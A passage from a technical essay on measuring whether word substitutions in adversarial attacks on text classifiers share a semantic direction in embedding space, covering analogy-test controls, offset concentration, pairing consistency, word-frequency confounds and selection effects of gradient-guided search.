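Montalvão counted nearness first, when almost the whole vocabulary remained to be ruled out, so its larger share of the bits doesn't make it about eight times as important as the offset. That left only 3.3 bits, and the offset supplied a little over half of them. A few bits can also change accuracy a lot. For nationalities, the offset cut the effective number of answers from about four to two, by his estimate, while accuracy rose from 29.5% to 68.8%.

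One part of BATS is closer to the case of adversarial substitutions. It contains synonyms, antonyms, parts and wholes, and broader and narrower terms. For these relations, he found that using the offset from another pair gave worse predictions than ignoring that pair. Using the offset lost 1.0 bit, doubling the effective number of possible answers, and accuracy fell from 0.7% to 0.3%. The result combines ten categories, so we can't tell how synonyms did by themselves, but it doesn't support the idea that one synonym pair predicts another.

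### Why adversarial pairs are harder to test

Linzen, Rogers and colleagues, Schluter, and Montalvão all used standard analogy questions, whose words were not chosen for being close together. Attackers do choose substitutes close to the original word, with a minimum cosine of 0.5 in TextFooler and 0.9 in Morris and colleagues' stricter version.

This puts b* close to b, so b* may be the nearest remaining word whatever the offset is. It also puts a* close to a, which makes the borrowed offset short. Two unit vectors with cosine s are separated by an offset of length √(2 − 2s), which is 1 for a cosine of 0.5 but only 0.45 for a cosine of 0.9. Adding a perpendicular offset of length 0.45 to b gives a point whose cosine with b is still 0.91.

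A meaningless offset of this length would do little to disturb the order of b's neighbours. If b* and a rival word have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, a random offset of length 0.45 in 300 dimensions typically changes the gap between their scores by less than 0.02. If b* was ahead of that rival by 0.05, it will almost always stay ahead. Every correct answer could therefore come from a pair in which the attacker happened to choose the closest neighbour.

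Not every adversarial pair has this problem. The attacker needs a candidate that fools the classifier, and this may be the original word's thirtieth neighbour. Taking the nearest neighbour then gives the wrong answer, so a correct answer from the standard formula would be stronger evidence of a meaningful direction. But the problem returns if the tester scores generously, for example by accepting b* anywhere among the ten nearest words. Strict similarity thresholds also make the problem worse, because they leave the attacker few candidates beyond the closest words.

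The effect should be strongest in the embeddings the attacker drew candidate words from, so the tester needs to repeat the controls in every embedding space used to measure the offsets.

### The controls

The table shows five controls for testing whether the offset from *bought* to *purchased* also leads from *helped* to *assisted*. Linzen's controls don't include the random offset, but it is useful here because adversarial offsets are so short.

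| Control | Where to search | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | Near helped + purchased − bought, with every word allowed | How often the offset is strong enough to leave *helped* behind and reach *assisted* |
| Neighbour only | Near *helped* | How often nearness is enough |
| Opposite offset | Near helped − purchased + bought | How often the answer survives a step in the wrong direction |
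| Reversed pairs | Near assisted + bought − purchased, looking for *helped* | How much the result depends on which end of the pair we start from |
| Random offset | Near *helped* plus a random vector as long as purchased − bought | How often any step of this length would do |

All except the first exclude the same words as the standard test. For the random offset, the tester should draw many vectors for each question and average the results. Random vectors may be too easy to beat, because real word vectors vary more in some directions than in others. A second set is therefore worth adding, made of offsets between unrelated pairs of neighbouring words and rescaled to the same length.

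Linzen also used a version that ignores a and searches near b + a*, which is helped + purchased in the example. It finds *assisted* if formal verbs lie close together, even if the step from everyday to formal differs for every verb. This version beat the nearest-neighbour version in ten of the fourteen relations, so it is a harder baseline. It matters whenever the substitutes are all of one kind.

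Suppose the standard test scores 40% on a collection of adversarial pairs. If the nearest neighbour alone scores 36% and random offsets score 35%, the borrowed offsets contribute almost nothing. If both controls score 5% and the opposite offset scores 2%, the offsets probably have some regularity. The tester should make these comparisons separately for each relation, because a handful of plurals could raise the overall average even if the other relations score poorly.

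The number of questions makes the results look more certain than they are. The 506 gender questions in Mikolov and colleagues' test come from only 23 word pairs. Each pair appears in 44 questions, so one unusual pair can affect many answers. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole word pairs and recompute the score each time, rather than treat the questions as independent.

Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a success. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a study of racial and religious bias whose researchers had accidentally posed their questions the wrong way round. The researchers still found biased answers to report because they searched a list of top results for each question. In a later version of that study, one of the reported words was, on average, in position 7,172. With a list that long, a tester could find a formal verb for any substitution.

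Plots of word pairs joined by parallel lines cannot replace the controls. Researchers usually make these plots with principal component analysis, which reduces the vectors to the two directions in which they vary most. Schluter points out that if the original words form one cluster and the substitutes another, the plot will show parallel lines whether or not the pairs are analogous. The direction between the clusters becomes one of the axes, and every line has to cross the gap.

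## Measuring whether substitutions share a direction

The analogy test checks for parallel offsets indirectly, by searching for a word. We can check directly by computing the cosines between the offsets. Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures based on these cosines after finding that analogy scores depend little on whether the offsets are parallel.

### What makes up an analogy score

Let o_a be the borrowed offset, a* − a, and let o_b be the true offset, b* − b. The analogy test scores b* by its cosine with b + o_a. The dot product in that cosine is

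(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b*

Since b* = b + o_b, we can split the last term and get

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* reflects the similarity between the two words of the tested pair, and o_a · o_b reflects the similarity between the offsets. The term o_a · b doesn't contain b*, so if all word vectors have the same length, it adds the same amount to every word's score and doesn't affect which word scores highest.

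In the first version of the toy space, *bought* is at (20, 10), *purchased* at (23, 11), *helped* at (10, 20) and *assisted* at (9, 23). The dot product for *assisted* is 600, of which 550 comes from its similarity to *helped*, 50 from the constant term, and nothing from the offsets, which are perpendicular. If we move *assisted* to (13, 19), the offsets have a cosine of 0.8 but contribute only 8 of the new total of 568.

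Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for BATS, which has 50 word pairs per relation, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The offset term was positive on average for every relation, but almost always smaller than the term for similarity within the pair. This is because the offsets in BATS aren't very parallel, not because they are short, since they are about as long as the word vectors. Adversarial offsets are often much shorter, so the offset term should contribute even less to their analogy scores.

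### Offset concentration

To remove the effect of length, we divide each offset by its own length, which gives a unit vector uᵢ for each of the N word pairs. Offset concentration is the average cosine between two different offsets:

offset concentration = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ uᵢ · uⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The average cosine between offsets is 1 if they all point the same way and about 0 if they point in random directions. But a high value alone doesn't establish a relation. Suppose two original words are at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and their substitutes are at (5, 0) and (5, 1). Both offsets are (5, 0), so their cosine is 1. If we swap the substitutes, the offsets become (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92. The offsets are still nearly parallel even though the words are paired wrongly, because the originals are clustered in one place and the substitutes in another.

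Moving the substitutes slightly, to (5, 0.6) and (5, 0.4), reverses the order. The true offsets then have a cosine of 0.97 and the swapped ones 0.99. Offset concentration is still very high, but the true pairing no longer has any advantage. Everyday and formal verbs could produce the same pattern if they occupied two separate regions of the embedding space.

### Pairing consistency

Pairing consistency measures what the true pairing adds. Fournier and colleagues keep the first words of the pairs in place and shuffle the second words, so that no word keeps its true partner. They compute all the cosines between the shuffled offsets and compare them with the cosines between the true offsets. The comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. They repeat this for 50 shuffles and take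 the average:

pairing consistency = (1/50) × Σ AUC(true cosines, cosines from shuffle s), summed over s = 1 to 50

An AUC of 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. The AUC depends only on which cosines are higher, not by how much. In the example with cosines of 1 and 0.92, the AUC is 1 although the gap is only 0.08. A tester should therefore also report the offset concentration of the true and the shuffled pairs.

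### What Fournier and colleagues found

The table gives their results for the word2vec vectors, averaged over the ten relations of each type. The encyclopedic relations include countries and capitals, and the lexicographic ones include synonyms and antonyms. All rows except the last give offset concentration.

| Word pairs | Inflected | Derived | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
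| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Second words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Second words from another type | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| **Pairing consistency of true pairs** | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

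Pairs of random words had an offset concentration of 0.000, so parallel offsets are unlikely to arise by chance. But offsets became concentrated when the words on just one side of the pairs belonged to a single category. In three of the four columns, at least one meaningless set of pairs was more concentrated than the true pairs. Pairing consistency was between 0.499 and 0.501 for all the meaningless sets, as expected.

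The encyclopedic relations come closest to the example with two separate groups. Shuffling their pairs lowers the offset concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of it comes from where the two categories lie. Derived words have a lower offset concentration than encyclopedic relations and a lower score on the standard analogy test, but their pairing consistency is clearly higher. For inflected forms, shuffling removes more than half of the concentration, which is good evidence that the pairing matters.

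Fournier and colleagues ran the same test on five other sets of embeddings. Dict2vec and Numberbatch also use external sources of knowledge about word meanings, and the vectors for BERT and GPT-2 are the fixed embeddings of their input tokens. These are the values of pairing consistency:

| Embeddings | Inflected | Derived | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
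| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT tokens | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the highest value in every column, but it solved only 36.0% of the questions about inflected forms on the standard analogy test, compared with 68.6% for word2vec. Ranking the two by analogy score would therefore reverse their order in the table.

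Fournier and colleagues want researchers to stop using the standard analogy test, but they also conclude that several popular embeddings encode linguistic relations as directions. Fournier and Dunbar later described the effect as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel. An average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained their own vectors on Wikipedia and obtained similar values. Pairing consistency over all of BATS was 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe, compared with averages of 0.657 for word2vec and 0.686 for GloVe across the four columns of Fournier and colleagues' results.

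The lexicographic column matters most for adversarial substitutions, and its results are the weakest. With word2vec, a true cosine exceeds a shuffled one only 53.9% of the time, and the average cosine of 0.031 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Montalvão points out that this is still above chance, although borrowed offsets made his predictions worse for the same type of relation. Both results can hold because an offset at 88 degrees to the true one has only a tiny component in the right direction, so adding it to a word mostly moves the word in an irrelevant direction.

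Ri and colleagues also looked for parallel differences in the raw counts of neighbouring words, before any training. For each pair, they subtracted one word's neighbour frequencies from the other's, then took the absolute value of the cosine between two such differences. True BATS pairs had higher values than shuffled ones overall. But comparing the pair *organized* and *arranged* with the pair *dollars* and *bucks* gave a value of 0.0006. They picked this example from the low end of the range, but it shows that two pairs of near-synonyms can differ in unrelated ways.

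### Studies that come close

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured offset concentration or pairing consistency on adversarial substitutions, so whether these substitutions follow a semantic direction has not been tested directly.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compared word substitutions by crowd workers with those of four automated attacks on a classifier of film reviews. In counter-fitted embeddings, the average cosine distance between the original word and its substitute was 0.47 for the crowd workers and ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for the automated attacks. One can't work out the direction of the substitutions from these distances.

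Formento and colleagues describe the offset of a word substitution as large, specific to the word pair and hard to predict. They were explaining why training on small perturbations of a fixed size prepares models poorly for real attacks. Taken strictly, their description would rule out a shared direction, but they did not compare the offsets with one another.

Gao and Oates (2019) came closest to measuring whether substitutions share a direction, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*. They searched for a single vector that would cause errors when added to the embedding of every token in every text. Adding a vector of length 0.2 cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier of film reviews from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 93.1%. The change to the embeddings was small, since each token kept on average more than 80% of its five nearest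 neighbours. This is good evidence that one direction can cause errors across many words.

However, Gao and Oates imposed the shared direction by using the same vector for all tokens, and they did not try to interpret it. When they turned the perturbation into real text for a classifier that judges whether sentences are acceptable English, the changes they printed were between *a* and *the*, from *and* to a comma, and from a full stop to a semicolon. Researchers could easily compute such a vector for a classifier and measure its cosine with the offsets of real substitutions, but this too would need a comparison with shuffled pairs.

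### Preparing the adversarial pairs

The test depends on the quality of the list of pairs. First, judges group the pairs by relation without seeing the vectors. They will probably not agree on a relation for many pairs, since Chiang and Lee's sorting of candidates left a large "other" group. These pairs should form a separate group, because dropping them would mean the result no longer describes the whole attack, and forcing them into the named groups would distort the results for those relations.

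Inflections are probably the easiest group to fill, though the judges would still need to sort them into plurals, past tenses and so on.

The tester then has to choose the order of the words in each pair. Ordering them from original to substitute tests whether the attack's steps point the same way, while a fixed order, such as singular to plural, tests whether the relation has a direction. The two orders can give very different results. Suppose the attack replaced a singular with its plural in 40 pairs and a plural with its singular in ten. If the offset concentration is 0.295 in the fixed order, it will be about 0.10 in the attack's order. Both values are worth reporting, along with the number of pairs that ran each way.

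Repeated words can also distort the measurement, because attacks make the same replacement in many texts. If ten of the 50 entries were *film* to *movie*, those ten identical offsets would by themselves raise the offset concentration by 0.037, which is more than the whole value for lexicographic relations in word2vec. Fournier and colleagues kept only the first pair for each repeated first word. With adversarial pairs, the tester should also keep each substitute only once, because two offsets that start from unrelated words but end at the same substitute will typically have a cosine of about 0.5. The tester should also remove one of any two near-duplicate pairs, such as *buy* to *purchase* and *bought* to *purchased*.

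The rest of the calculation is the same as the one Fournier and colleagues used. As in the analogy test, the tester should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pairs.

### Why plain shuffling is a weak baseline

Attackers choose words that are close to the original, unlike the compilers of BATS. For example, *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) allows only words within a distance of 0.5 from the original in counter-fitted space. Shuffling the pairs destroys this closeness along with the relation. It could pair *bought* with a substitute for *banana*, which no attacker would have considered. If the true pairs do better than the shuffled ones, we can't tell whether the closeness or the relation is responsible.

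The earlier example shows the problem if we exchange the long and short distances. Suppose the originals are at (0, 0) and (0, 5), and the substitutes are at (1, 0) and (1, 5). The true offsets are both (1, 0), with a cosine of 1. The swapped offsets are (1, 5) and (1, −5), with a cosine of −0.92. The gap is large even though both substitutes lie only a little to the right of their originals. The pairs could match everyday verbs with formal ones, or they could share no relation and just be words that this attack tends to favour.

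Shuffling doesn't change the sum of the offsets, because it uses the same originals and substitutes. Any displacement the substitutes have in common therefore remains. But the individual offsets get longer because they now run between unrelated words, so the common displacement becomes a much smaller share of each one.

We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and each substitute has a cosine of 0.9 with its original, so the squared length of each offset is 0.2. Suppose also that a tenth of that squared length lies along a direction common to the whole collection. The average cosine between true offsets is then 0.1. Shuffled offsets have a squared length of about 2, and the average cosine between them is only about 0.01. In 300 dimensions, if the vectors are otherwise random, pairing consistency is about 0.88. This is higher than word2vec's value for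 inflected forms, even though nine tenths of each offset's squared length is random and nothing in the example ties the common direction to a relation of meaning.

A harder shuffle would exchange substitutes only between originals that are close to each other. If *bought* and *obtained* are neighbours, each could receive the other's substitute. The words in the wrong pairs would be nearly as close together as those in the true pairs, so any remaining advantage for the true pairs would be stronger evidence about the pairing itself. The judges should check that the new pairs aren't also good examples of the relation, as *bought* and *acquired* would be, because such pairs would make the baseline too strict.

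The choice of shuffle can greatly change a result. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reports an example from a different field, in which each image is paired with an item from another kind of data and a score measures how similar the two sets of vectors are. Ordinary shuffling lowered the score from 0.719 to 0.013. When each image was instead paired with a "hard negative", a wrong item that is easily confused with the right one, the score fell only to 0.659. With the ordinary shuffle alone, nearly all of the score would have seemed to depend on the exact pairing.

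A second baseline, which requires no shuffling, compares the cosines between offsets in the same relation with the cosines between offsets in different relations, all from the same attack. Every offset comes from a real substitution that passed the same similarity threshold. If the offsets for formal verbs are as parallel to the offsets for plurals as they are to each other, their common direction comes from the attack or its candidate source rather than from formality. Comparing the substitutions with rejected candidates for the same original word also helps to separate the effects of the attacker's search.

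### Testing the direction on new pairs

If a group passes these comparisons, the natural next step is to average its unit offsets and treat the result as the direction of the relation. It is then tempting to measure how well the same pairs fit that average, but each offset has helped to create the direction that it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues derive the size of this bias. The average cosine between N offsets and their own mean direction is

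√[1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × offset concentration]

With 50 pairs and an offset concentration of 0, this is still 0.14. With 10 pairs it is 0.32, which could easily be mistaken for a weak semantic direction.

The solution is to compute the direction from some of the pairs and measure its cosine with the others. Lexicographic relations in word2vec typically have an offset concentration of 0.031. At that concentration, 50 pairs would have an average cosine of 0.22 with their own mean direction, but new pairs would average only about 0.14. The tester should run the shuffled pairs through the same split, because two separate groups of words will produce a direction that fits new pairs even when the words are paired at random.

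How the tester splits the pairs also matters, because a random split will usually put similar words on both sides. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, studied pairs of parts and wholes, such as *wheel* and *car*, in the embeddings of language models. They found that the parts of particular classes of objects occupied coherent regions, but found no general part-whole relation. With adversarial pairs, a direction computed from verbs of buying and selling might fit other such verbs but fail on verbs of helping. To support the claim that an attack moves words along a formality direction, the tester should hold out whole topics, and ideally also whole texts and a second attack that draws its candidate words from a different source.

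## Checking word rarity, search selection and the classifier's own sensitivity

A component shared by the offsets in a group of substitutions is unlikely to be an accident if it also appears in pairs from new topics and from a second attack. It could still have a source other than meaning. It could come from word rarity, since substitutes are usually rarer than the words they replace and word vectors partly reflect how often a word occurs. It could also come from the search, since attackers look for offsets that point along the gradient, which makes the chosen offsets resemble one another. Or the classifier may be sensitive to a direction with no readable meaning.

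### How much rarer the substitutes are

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in a classifier's training texts. They trained the classifier, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), on film reviews and attacked it in four ways. A random attack swaps randomly chosen words for random WordNet synonyms. A "prioritised" attack also chooses the words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The other two attacks are PWWS and a genetic algorithm from 2018, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered texts.

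The table gives the results for IMDB. Frequencies are averages of the natural logarithm of the word count. The classifier's accuracy was 93.4% before the attacks.

| Attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Substitutes seen in training | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 47.7% |
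| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 41.0% |

On this scale, a difference of 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other. The words that PWWS replaced were therefore roughly 12 times as common as their substitutes, or 7 times if we leave out substitutes that never occur in the training reviews.

But rarity doesn't explain which attacks succeed. The random attack has the widest frequency gap and does the least damage. The prioritised attack picks positions in the same way and its substitutes are slightly more common on average, yet it cuts accuracy to 41.5%. So the synonyms that worked against RoBERTa were not, on average, rarer than randomly chosen ones. Most of the gap seems to come from the pool of candidate synonyms, because people tend to write the common word and most of its synonyms are rarer.

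Against the LSTM, an older kind of network, the prioritised attack's search did favour rare words. Its substitutes averaged 2.8, compared with 3.5 for the random attack.

Mozes and colleagues later compared crowd workers with automated attacks. The gap was only 0.6 for the crowd workers, whose substitutes were a little more than half as common as the originals, and 1.5 to 2.5 for the automated attacks. People can therefore fool a classifier without relying much on rare words. The gap was also nearly the same whether or not the altered text fooled the classifier. For TextFooler it was 2.5 in both cases. If rarity were the main cause of the errors, we would expect rarer substitutes in the texts that fooled the classifier. However, this comparison covers whole texts, so we can't use it to tell which of several replacements mattered.

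### Evidence that rarity matters

In their 2020 paper, Mozes and colleagues also built a detector based on the frequency gap. It replaces every word below a chosen frequency with the most common of its GloVe neighbours and WordNet synonyms, then runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text. On IMDB it caught between 76.4% and 92.0% of successful attacks, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, it caught between 57.0% and 74.7% and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered sentences.

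These are good results for such a simple rule, but they don't isolate the effect of rarity. In the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", PWWS had replaced *smart* with *impertinent* and *sweet* with *odoriferous*. The detector put both original words back, which removed the rare words but also every other difference between the two versions, including the difference in meaning.

Mozes and colleagues also ran a more direct test, allowing only substitutes about as common as the words they replaced. The attacks became much less effective, but the rule also left the attackers with fewer candidates, as Mozes and colleagues point out. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of candidates at random.

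In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted how often each n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) in a text occurs in the training data, then averaged the counts over the text. They tested six attacks on three kinds of classifier, using film reviews and news stories. The average count fell in 91.27% of the adversarial texts for single words, 93.51% for two-word sequences, 87.29% for three-word sequences and 72.56% for four-word sequences.

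Substituting a more common word can still produce rarer two-word sequences. In one example, an attack replaces *impressed*, which occurs 6 times in the training data, with *stunning*, which occurs 22 times. But the altered review contains "be stunning" and "stunning by", which never occur in the training data because they are bad grammar. A low count for a two-word sequence can therefore indicate an ungrammatical substitution rather than an unfamiliar word.

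The 93.51% would also be easier to interpret alongside the figure for random substitutions, because people mostly use common word combinations, and almost any change is likely to break some of them.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues avoids this problem because no attacker picked the words for their effect. They made random substitutions in test reviews to create one version with a lower average count and another with a higher one. The classifiers did worse on the lower-count versions than on the original reviews, and about as well on the higher-count versions. This is better evidence that rarity itself causes some errors.

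Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on mixtures of synonyms, giving more weight to the synonyms that made the text rarer. Average accuracy on IMDB under three attacks rose from 10.7% to 69.3% when they set the weights by two-word counts, and to 68.2% when they used the gradient. On news stories, the gradient did slightly better, with 86.1% compared with 85.5%. Frequency can apparently replace the gradient in this kind of training, though both methods also teach the classifier to treat synonyms alike, which may account for much of the gain. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) similarly reports that a defence that replaces words at random before classification worked better when the choice of words took their frequency into account.

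### Rarity as a direction in the embedding

Rarity can make offsets parallel only if embeddings record it consistently. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015) tested its effect on single words by editing Wikipedia before training word2vec vectors on it. About half the occurrences of a word such as *squad* were replaced with the invented word SQUAD_1, a quarter with SQUAD_2, an eighth with SQUAD_3, and so on. The invented words occur in the same kinds of sentences, so they have the same meaning but different frequencies. Their vectors pointed in steadily more different directions as the gap in frequency grew. The offset from SQUAD_1 to SQUAD_4 is therefore not zero, even though the two words mean the same thing.

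The vectors of the more common versions were also longer. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in language models, where frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. Rescaling all vectors to length 1 removes these length differences but leaves the change of direction.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that frequency shifts the vectors of different words in a common way. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which destroys every context but keeps each word's frequency, and trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText vectors on the result. Words of different frequency still occupied different regions of the space. The two directions in which the vectors varied most both followed frequency closely, as they did in vectors trained on the unshuffled text.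 The cosine between words depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

Word rarity can distort a measurement that looks purely semantic. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing *he*, retrained the embeddings, and measured whether other words were closer to *she* or to *he*. With GloVe vectors, when *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*.

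Word frequency may also have its own axis. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) rotated skip-gram vectors to make their axes as independent as possible, and found one axis that followed word frequency rather than any particular meaning. Language models have something comparable. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), the vectors they use to predict the next token contain a few dimensions with unusually large values, and setting those dimensions to zero makes the model predict common tokens less often and rare ones more often.

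Even a small frequency component can affect offset concentration. If every offset in a collection has a cosine of 0.2 with a common frequency direction and is otherwise random, the average cosine between two offsets is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, more than the 0.031 that Fournier and colleagues found for synonyms, antonyms and similar relations in word2vec. Formality is especially hard to separate from frequency, because formal words such as *purchased* and *commenced* are usually rarer than *bought* and *began*.

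### How to match pairs for frequency

For each adversarial pair, the tester can look for a comparison pair with similar word frequencies but without the proposed relation. The easiest source is the list of rejected candidates for the same original word. If *purchased* replaced *bought*, the tester picks a rejected candidate that is about as common as *purchased* but that judges did not rate as more formal than *bought*. Valentini and colleagues grouped words by powers of ten in frequency, but narrower groups, such as words within a factor of two of each other, would suit this purpose better. The tester then compares the offset concentration of the adversarial and comparison pairs, and reports how many adversarial pairs had no match.

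How often a word appears in the text used to train the embeddings affects where its vector lies, while how often it appears in the classifier's own training data affects how well the classifier has learned to handle it. The two frequencies can differ, since a word can be common in Wikipedia and almost absent from film reviews.

Substitutions that replace a rare word with a common one are particularly useful because their frequency component should point the opposite way from that of common-to-rare pairs. If judges find the wording more formal in both kinds of pairs, and all the offsets still point the same way, frequency can't be the reason.

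A tester who can retrain the embeddings could also use Wilson and Schakel's method. The tester would randomly relabel some occurrences of *bought* in the training text as BOUGHT_2, choosing the proportion so that BOUGHT_2 is as rare as *purchased* relative to the remaining occurrences of *bought*. The offset between the two versions reflects frequency and chance, not meaning. Averaging such offsets over many words gives a frequency direction, which the tester can subtract from the adversarial offsets before comparing them. Estimating this direction from ordinary common and rare words would be riskier because rare words are more formal on average, so subtracting it could remove some of the formality the test is meant to find.

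### How a search lines up random offsets

Even if frequency plays no role, a search such as HotFlip's can make offsets more parallel by favouring those that point along the gradient. We can calculate the size of this effect for candidates with random directions.

Take offsets of equal length in d dimensions. The cosine between a random offset and a fixed gradient averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For 300 dimensions that is 0.058. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact mathematics behind the common observation that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The distribution of the cosine is close to a normal distribution, so if the attacker picks the best of K offsets,

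expected cosine with the gradient ≈ m(K) / √d

where m(K) is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for it:

m(K) ≈ [0.2069 × ln(ln K) + 0.942]⁴

When two offsets from different positions are each the best of their own K candidates, scored against the same gradient, each has the expected component along that gradient and is otherwise random. The expected cosine between them is therefore the square of each offset's expected cosine with the gradient.

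| Candidates, K | m(K) | Cosine with the gradient | Cosine between two chosen offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 30,000 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.057 |

Searching 30,000 candidates, roughly BERT's whole vocabulary, is enough alone to make the offsets almost twice as concentrated as the lexicographic relations in word2vec. Searching 50 candidates, a common set size, produces a little more than half that concentration.

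Averaging the offsets makes the problem worse, because their random parts cancel while the component along the gradient remains. The mean of 50 offsets, each the best of 50 random candidates, would have a cosine of about 0.68 with the gradient. Offsets from new pairs in the same attack would have an average cosine of about 0.09 with that mean. The mean direction would therefore generalise to held-out pairs, although every candidate was random.

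These figures rest on several assumptions:

- **Random directions.** Real word vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the space behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. With 100 effective dimensions and 50 candidates, the cosine between two chosen offsets rises to 0.05.
- **The same gradient everywhere.** Gradients differ between texts and between positions in a text. If two gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the expected cosine between the chosen offsets is half as large. If the gradients are perpendicular, it is zero.
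- **Equal lengths.** HotFlip's rule also rewards long offsets, so a long offset that points less directly along the gradient can win. This weakens the effect.
- **A choice among candidates for one word.** Some attackers choose the position and the substitute together. With 100 positions and 50 candidates for each, K is 5,000, and the cosine between two chosen offsets is about 0.045 if the gradient is the same at every position.
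- **A choice by gradient.** TextFooler and PWWS run the classifier on each candidate instead. The effect should then be smaller to the extent that the classifier's response departs from the linear estimate.

Shuffling the pairs won't reveal the problem, because it mostly dilutes whatever component the chosen offsets share. Measuring the cosine between the chosen offsets and the gradient won't reveal it either, because the attacker selected those offsets for their alignment with the gradient. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to test and then to test it.

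### Comparing chosen with rejected candidates

The saved candidate lists allow a better control. For every position, the tester takes the offset to the chosen substitute and the offset to one randomly selected rejected candidate. The tester then computes the offset concentration of each set. Repeating the random selection a thousand times shows how much the result varies. If the chosen offsets have a concentration of 0.10 and the rejected ones 0.09, the candidate source explains almost all of the concentration. The rejected candidates must satisfy the same constraints as the chosen ones, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of the constraints.

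If the rejected offsets have a concentration of only 0.02, most of the shared component comes from the search. That still doesn't establish a semantic direction, because a search can create a shared component by itself, as calculated above.

To measure this effect on real candidates, the tester can repeat the search with false gradients, for example by applying the same random rotation to all the real ones. This keeps the gradients' lengths and the angles between them but breaks their connection with the classifier. The tester then picks the highest-scoring candidate at each position and computes the concentration again. Repeating this for many rotations takes little compute, because it needs only inner products and no further runs of the classifier. If the choices made with the real gradients are no more parallel than those made with the false ones, selection is enough to explain the concentration.

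A random rotation may point the gradients in directions along which real candidates hardly vary, which would make the false choices too weak a comparison. Gradients from a different classifier with the same embeddings are a stricter one. For the film-review classifier, the second classifier could sort the same reviews by something irrelevant to sentiment, such as whether the film is a comedy.

The tester can also subtract from each offset its component along the gradient at that position, then compare the remainders. In the random example, the remainders would have an average cosine of zero. A formality component that remains after the subtraction can't be a simple product of the search. But if formality does cause errors, some of it must lie along the gradient. The subtraction then removes part of the evidence, so a negative result is inconclusive.

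### Directions that work without a readable meaning

Selection can align offsets from different texts only if the gradients in those texts are similar. They would be similar in a very simple classifier that averages the embeddings of all the words in a review and calls the review positive if the inner product of that average with a fixed vector w is above zero. The error then grows fastest in the direction −w at every word of every positive review, so an attacker who follows the gradient will keep choosing substitutions whose offsets have a component along −w.

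Training sets w to whatever separates the labelled reviews. So w will reflect some real differences in sentiment, but it can also reflect coincidences, such as the name of an actor who mostly appeared in bad films. It need not correspond to any relation that a reader could name.

The shared vector that Gao and Oates computed plays a similar role in BERT, though BERT is far more complicated. They started with a vector of zeros, repeatedly moved it along the gradient of the average error over many texts, and shortened it whenever it exceeded a fixed length. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on texts they had not used to compute the vector.

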